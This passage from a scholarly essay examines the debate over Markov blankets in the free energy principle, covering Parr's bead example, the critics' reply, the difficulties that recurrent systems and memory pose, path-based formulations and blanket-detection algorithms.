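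Adding a fourth bead solves the problem. In a row μ, a, s, η joined by three springs, the internal bead μ does not push on s, and the external bead η does not push on a. Bead a is then active and bead s is sensory, and together they form a blanket that passes the ordinary test. Parr could have used this chain and reached the same conclusion.

Parr defines a model as a joint distribution over states, but this doesn't determine whether μ directly affects s. That depends on the equations of motion, and different equations can have the same steady-state density. For example, adding a circulating flow between a and s can make s respond directly to μ without changing the joint distribution. By Parr's definition the model is then unchanged, but s no longer counts as sensory. Relatedly, *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets* (2022) shows that a missing connection between two states implies conditional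 independence only in certain cases. Parr could answer by defining the model as a distribution over whole histories, which would record how the system moves. His current argument shows that the critics' two blankets share a definition of independence, but not that a Friston blanket requires nothing more.

### From the blanket to the distribution

Bruineberg and colleagues share Parr's premise that conditional independence is relative to a model, and they used it as a section heading. They take it as a reason to doubt that blankets can locate real boundaries, whereas Parr asks what sort of model would suffice.

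Something can be relative to a model and still be real. The correlation between height and weight exists only relative to a population, but once a statistician has chosen the population, the correlation is no longer up to them. Blankets can work the same way. Suppose someone secretly adds a third spring, half as stiff as the others, directly between the outer beads. In the anchored illustration, those beads now have a correlation of 1/3 even when you know the middle bead's position. Enough measurements would reveal this, and a scientist who insisted on the old blanket would be wrong. The scientist still chooses to measure three positions, and Parr's 2020 commentary had stressed that the choice of system is the scientist's.

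Parr's reply moves the question from the blanket to the distribution. If a steady-state density records how often a system really visits each of its states, its blankets are facts about the system, as correlations are, but if the density is only a convenient summary, so are the blankets. Parr calls such a density a source of models, which fits either reading, and his commentary does not address the choice between realism and instrumentalism.

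Two of his collaborators also denied that there are two kinds of blanket and went further on this question. In his commentary, *Maps and territories, smoke, and mirrors* (2022), Friston answers "Yes and no" to whether Pearl and Friston blankets differ. He says both are ordinary Markov blankets, but Pearl blankets are applied to static networks and Friston blankets to changing systems. A changing system also requires a choice between two probability densities, the steady-state density and the density over paths. He thinks the move to such systems is probably what has puzzled philosophers. Parr's bead example uses only the steady-state density.

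Friston then says that the free energy principle uses blankets "in an ontologically robust sense", to model the actual boundaries of living systems. He adds that one may be a realist or an instrumentalist about the features of the map, so his "ontological" describes what the models are about and leaves open whether their parts exist. He also denies that any one blanket is privileged, but says the choice is still not arbitrary. The bead example supports both claims. You may treat the left bead or the right bead as the inside, but no choice makes the left bead a blanket between the other two. However, this gives no reason to regard one permissible division rather than another as the edge of an organism.

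Ramstead (2021), who thanks Parr and Friston among others for discussions, defends an instrumentalist reading in his commentary *The empire strikes back*, on which scientific models are literally false but useful fictions. A model of an organism that infers its surroundings is one more scientific model, so he sees no robust difference between inference with a model and inference within one. Blankets yield models of boundaries, which scientists can compare by how well they account for data. The hidden spring shows how such a comparison could work. It would work less well between models with different variables, such as one of positions and one of gaps, because these do not describe quite the same data.

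Ramstead compares blankets to whole numbers to explain how one object can behave differently in two settings. The numbers 1 and 2 are the same objects in the natural numbers and the real numbers, but only the real numbers include others between them, infinitely many. The analogy fits Parr's position well, with the number system corresponding to the model. But it also supports the critics, because a theorem can fail when the same objects appear in a larger system. For example, every non-empty set of natural numbers has a smallest member, but the set of positive real numbers does not. Likewise, what statisticians have established about blankets in static networks must be proved again for systems that move, even if the blanket is the same object in both.

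## The authors' answer to Parr and the debate since 2022

Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022) answered all 35 commentaries in a single reply, *The Emperor Is Naked*, which went online on 29 September 2022. Their table of themes lists only Parr under "spatial boundaries". When they sort commentators from realist to instrumentalist in the text, they leave him out, which is fair, since he took no side on that question.

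Bruineberg and colleagues accept that Pearl defines a blanket by conditional probabilities and that it therefore belongs to a model. But they answer "a resounding no" to the question of whether Friston blankets and Pearl blankets are the same thing. A Friston blanket requires sparse coupling, a condition on how the system moves, in addition to the conditional independence that defines a Pearl blanket.

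Their evidence comes from *Some Interesting Observations on the Free Energy Principle*, where Parr and his co-authors Friston and Da Costa wrote that the principle "only applies to Markov blankets that emerge under sparse flows". So a set of variables can pass Pearl's test without the principle applying to it. This is a good point, and Parr never mentions sparse coupling in his commentary.

Another quotation from the same paper supports them less. In it, Friston, Da Costa and Parr note that a system's present state can separate its past from its future, but that present states of this kind are not blankets of the steady-state density. Bruineberg and colleagues insert the word "Pearl" into the quotation and treat it as evidence for two kinds of blanket, but it fits Parr's view at least as well. The same test gives different blankets because it is applied to two different models, a distribution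 over past, present and future, and the steady-state density, which has no variables for the past or future.

The two sides differ partly over where to put the extra conditions. The critics attach them to the blanket, while Parr could attach them to the model, provided his models described how a system moves.

The critics also cite Parr to support their own point that a model reveals real boundaries only if the mapping from model to target preserves structure. An underground map preserves the order of stations but not the distances between them. Parr's question about what entitles anyone to plot three beads on one line is about structure, but his three conditions concern only the density, which could satisfy them all without describing any real beads. The sections of the critics' response on the formalism and on metaphysics discuss neither the beads nor the conditions, although Parr had offered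 them as an answer to something the target article left open.

Later, Bruineberg and colleagues name Parr and Friston among those who implicitly treat inference with a model as equivalent to inference within one. They explain the mistake with the Game of Life, a grid of squares that are each alive or dead. A live square survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead square comes alive if exactly three are. Within the game, it makes sense to say that three live neighbours cause a birth. But nothing follows about causes in our world until someone specifies what the squares and births stand for.

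The charge doesn't fit Parr well. His commentary explicitly distinguishes a scientist's model from the model a sentient system itself has. He also specifies that his variables are the positions and velocities of beads, and he never suggests that the beads infer anything. The critics have a point about his definition, though, because a joint distribution contains no information about who is using it or for what.

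### Do sparse influences produce a blanket?

A more substantial question is whether living systems meet the extra conditions. In *Recurrent, nonequilibrium systems and the Markov blanket assumption*, Aguilera and Buckley (2022) distinguish a system's structural connections (which parts influence which) from its functional ones (which parts are statistically dependent). In a Bayesian network without loops, you can identify the blanket from the structural connections. Organisms have loops, and many of their influences are stronger in one direction than the other. With two colleagues, Aguilera and Buckley analysed linear systems with these features and found that, for most parameter settings, sparse connections do not produce a blanket.

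Even a one-way chain shows the problem. Suppose an external state η pushes a blanket state b, which pushes an internal state μ:

dη/dt = −η + noise

db/dt = −b + 2η + noise

dμ/dt = −μ + 2b + noise

If the three noises are independent and each has strength Γ = 1, the steady-state covariances are

| | η | b | μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **η** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **b** | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| **μ** | 1 | 4 | 9 |

The external state never acts on the internal state directly, so sparse coupling holds. But given b, the covariance of η and μ is 1 − (1 × 4)/3 = −1/3, which corresponds to a correlation of −0.21. This happens because μ responds to b with a delay. If η is high for a given current value of b, then b has probably been rising, and μ still reflects its earlier, lower value.

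If neighbouring states instead influence each other equally in both directions, and weakly enough for the system to settle, the dependence is exactly zero. Parr's beads behave this way because a spring pushes equally hard on both its ends.

Friston, Da Costa and Parr had proposed restrictions on a system's circulating flow that would guarantee a blanket. Aguilera and Buckley reply that recurrent connections make these restrictions even harder to satisfy. They accept that some systems have blankets, and their calculations cover only linear systems. Their result also concerns exact independence. If both influences in the chain are half as strong, the remaining correlation is only −0.04, which few experiments on living cells could detect. An approximate blanket may be good enough for many purposes, but researchers have to measure its quality.

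In *Stochastic Chaos and Markov Blankets*, Parr and his collaborators acknowledge that the densities behind the four-part division are "generally assumed without proof or demonstration". They tried to derive such a density from the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos with three variables. A single Lorenz system offered no useful partition, because its third variable was independent of the other two. When they linked two such systems through their first variables, they found blankets. However, they used a Gaussian approximation, and they note that its steady state may differ from that of the original equations.

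### The telephone number in the box

Virgo, Rosas and Biehl (2022), in *Embracing sensorimotor history*, argue that a steady-state blanket is too restrictive even where it exists. If b separates μ from η, then

I(μ; η) ≤ I(b; η)

where I is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. Internal states can therefore hold no more information about the outside than the blanket holds at that moment. But suppose a friend gives you a telephone number on a piece of paper, and you memorise it and put the paper in a box. If the number has seven random digits, your brain and the paper share about 23 bits of information, while your current sensations contain none of it.

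Parr and his co-authors had considered a similar problem a year earlier, in "Memory and Markov Blankets". They located memory in the period before a system settles back to its steady state. They allow that the extra dependence between inside and outside may last for years.

They measured this dependence as the mutual information between internal and external states given the blanket. In their simulations, stronger noise erased the dependence faster. It lasted longer when the steady state let internal and external states vary widely, because the system was then pulled less strongly toward its usual values. It could also fade and return, since a change in internal states could alter external states through the blanket and so restore the dependence. They relate the range of durations to biology, where neurons' activity changes within a fraction of a second but the strength of synapses changes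 over minutes to hours.

This shows that a steady-state blanket is compatible with some dependence on the past, but not that it is compatible with ordinary memory. Let b₀ be what you saw earlier and b what you sense now. A blanket at steady state requires

0 = average of Cov(μ, η | b, b₀) + Cov(E[μ | b, b₀], E[η | b, b₀])

where the average and the second covariance are taken over everything you might have seen earlier. Consider the last digit of the telephone number. Different sightings leave different digits in your head and in the box, and the two match, so the second term is positive. The first term would then have to be negative, meaning that, among people who saw the same digit, those with a higher digit in the box would tend to remember a lower one. But everyone who saw a 7 has a 7 in the box, so the first term is zero and the sum cannot be.

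Parr could reply that a person's steady state is a distant limit in which everything has been forgotten. But then the blanket would not describe any moment of the person's life. Bruineberg and colleagues similarly conclude that the principle's most interesting applications are away from steady state, and so without Friston blankets. They add that many active inference models successfully use past information without depending on such blankets.

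### Blankets over histories

Virgo and colleagues suggest a remedy, which is to condition on the whole history of the blanket states:

μₜ ⊥ ηₜ | bₜ, bₜ₋₁, bₜ₋₂, …

The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of". Conditioning on the full history of b works for the telephone number, because the history includes the moment when you read it. It also works for the one-way chain, because once you have a complete record of b, the only other thing that affects μ is its own noise, which is independent of η.

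Proponents of the principle have since moved in this direction. In 2023, Friston, Parr and five others published *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things*, which formulates the principle in terms of the paths a system takes. *A framework for the use of generative modelling in non-equilibrium statistical mechanics* (2024) also starts from models of how the states or trajectories of coupled objects depend on each other. This approach suits Parr's thesis, since a distribution over trajectories is still a joint distribution. But it makes the blanket less like a physical boundary, because a record of everything that has happened at a cell membrane, unlike the membrane itself, has no present location.

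Finding a blanket in a real system is also a problem. In *Enough blanket metaphysics, time for data-driven heuristics*, Rorot, Korbak and colleagues (2022) object that the available methods need a full mathematical description of the system at the outset, which defeats the practical purpose of looking for a blanket. The philosopher Kathryn Nave points out in her commentary that organisms constantly replace their material, so she thinks a cell is more like a candle flame than a pendulum. If a blanket consists of particular molecules, it will be gone long before the organism dies.

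Jeff Beck and Maxwell Ramstead's *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) partly answers both objections. From incomplete observations of a system's small parts, their algorithm learns how the parts behave while labelling each one as internal to an object, on its boundary or outside it. The labels can change over time, so the algorithm can follow a flame along a burning fuse, one of their test cases. It can also label the parts of a simulated cell. Beck had taken a position close to Parr's in his own 2022 commentary, arguing that any philosophical difference between the two blankets comes from what people apply them to.

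The algorithm makes the choice of blanket less arbitrary, because data can provide evidence against a bad labelling. But users still have to supply the general form of the model. And since the algorithm finds boundaries in fuses as well as cells, it can't distinguish the boundaries of living things from other boundaries.

### Seeing and doing

In their commentary, Btesh and colleagues complain that researchers have drawn blankets around single neurons, eyes, brains and whole organisms. They call this flexibility "dangerously confused" and cite Parr's 2020 commentary, "Choosing a Markov blanket", as acknowledging that blankets can be drawn in many places. Parr's commentary partly defends the practice, since it ties each choice of blanket to a different claim about what is inferring what. But Btesh and colleagues also think the flexibility hides the difference between observing something and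 bringing it about.

They give the example of a light in a house. Suppose somebody else is home on half of all evenings, and the light is on 90% of the time when they are home and 10% of the time when they are not. If you see the light on, the chance that somebody is home rises to 90%. If you turn it on yourself, the chance stays at 50%. You can't work out which calculation to use from the joint distribution of light and occupancy alone. You also need to know that whether somebody is home affects whether the light is on, and not the reverse. Btesh and colleagues cite experiments suggesting that even rats distinguish a light that signals food from one they have turned on themselves.

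This exposes a limit of Parr's definition of a model. A joint distribution is enough to identify a blanket, but an agent choosing what to do also needs to represent causes, including its own actions. Btesh and colleagues conclude that the blankets that matter for cognition are in an agent's representation of itself and the world. Bruineberg and colleagues reply that causation doesn't distinguish their two kinds of blanket, since neither requires a causal reading of the model.

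### Literalism and idealisation

Much of the philosophical debate concerns what must be true of an organism for a blanket to represent its boundary. In their commentary, Kiverstein and Kirchhoff accuse the critics of a "literalist fallacy", the assumption that organisms must literally possess Markov blankets if Friston blankets are to represent real boundaries. To borrow the target article's comparison, there is no contour line on a hillside, but the height it records is real. In *The Literalist Fallacy & the Free Energy Principle* (journal version 2025), Kirchhoff, Kiverstein and Robertson apply the idea to the principle as a whole. They argue that mismatches between the principle and the systems it describes are not a good reason to become an instrumentalist.

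Bruineberg and colleagues answer that they had already separated realism from literalism. Realists still need "a stable and non-arbitrary mapping" between the model and the organism, and so far, they say, people have applied the formalism only to toy models in which the mapping is assumed. In Parr's example, it is clear which variable stands for which bead, but a cell has no predefined list of variables.

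Michael Kirchhoff, who led the 2018 paper on living boundaries that Parr co-wrote, argues in his book *The Idealized Mind* (2025) that explaining the brain as a system that performs probabilistic inference requires idealising it. In *The Physics of ‘As If’*, a commentary on the book, Friston explains that "model" is a technical term in this literature for a probability distribution over observations and their hidden causes, which is close to the definition Parr proposed in 2022. Friston says that an organism with a blanket behaves "as if" it were inferring those causes, and he uses the phrase to mark a mathematical equivalence. *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy* (2022) uses the same wording for any "thing" that exists separately from its surroundings.

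Friston denies that "as if" has to mean "approximately". An astronomer can treat the moon as a sphere with only a position and a velocity, and Friston says this description is exact at that scale, although somebody who wants to land there needs to know about the craters. He thinks the dynamics of large groups of neurons can likewise be described exactly as inference at a suitable scale.

Kirchhoff answers in *Response to Karl Friston* that the description of the moon is exact only in a theoretical vacuum. He compares the principle to Galileo's law of equal heights, under which a ball released on one side of a U-shaped track rises to the same height on the other. Friction and air resistance keep any real ball from quite reaching that height, but the law is valid in an idealised model. Kirchhoff says this does not discredit the principle. But his position is more cautious than that of the 2018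 paper, which described organisms as though they really had blankets.

The comparison with Galileo also suggests what evidence would help. An experimenter can polish the track and watch the ball rise closer to its starting height. For a cell, the equivalent would be measuring how much its inside still reveals about its surroundings once the state of the membrane is known. If Aguilera and Buckley are right, we can't infer how small that amount is from the membrane's existence alone.
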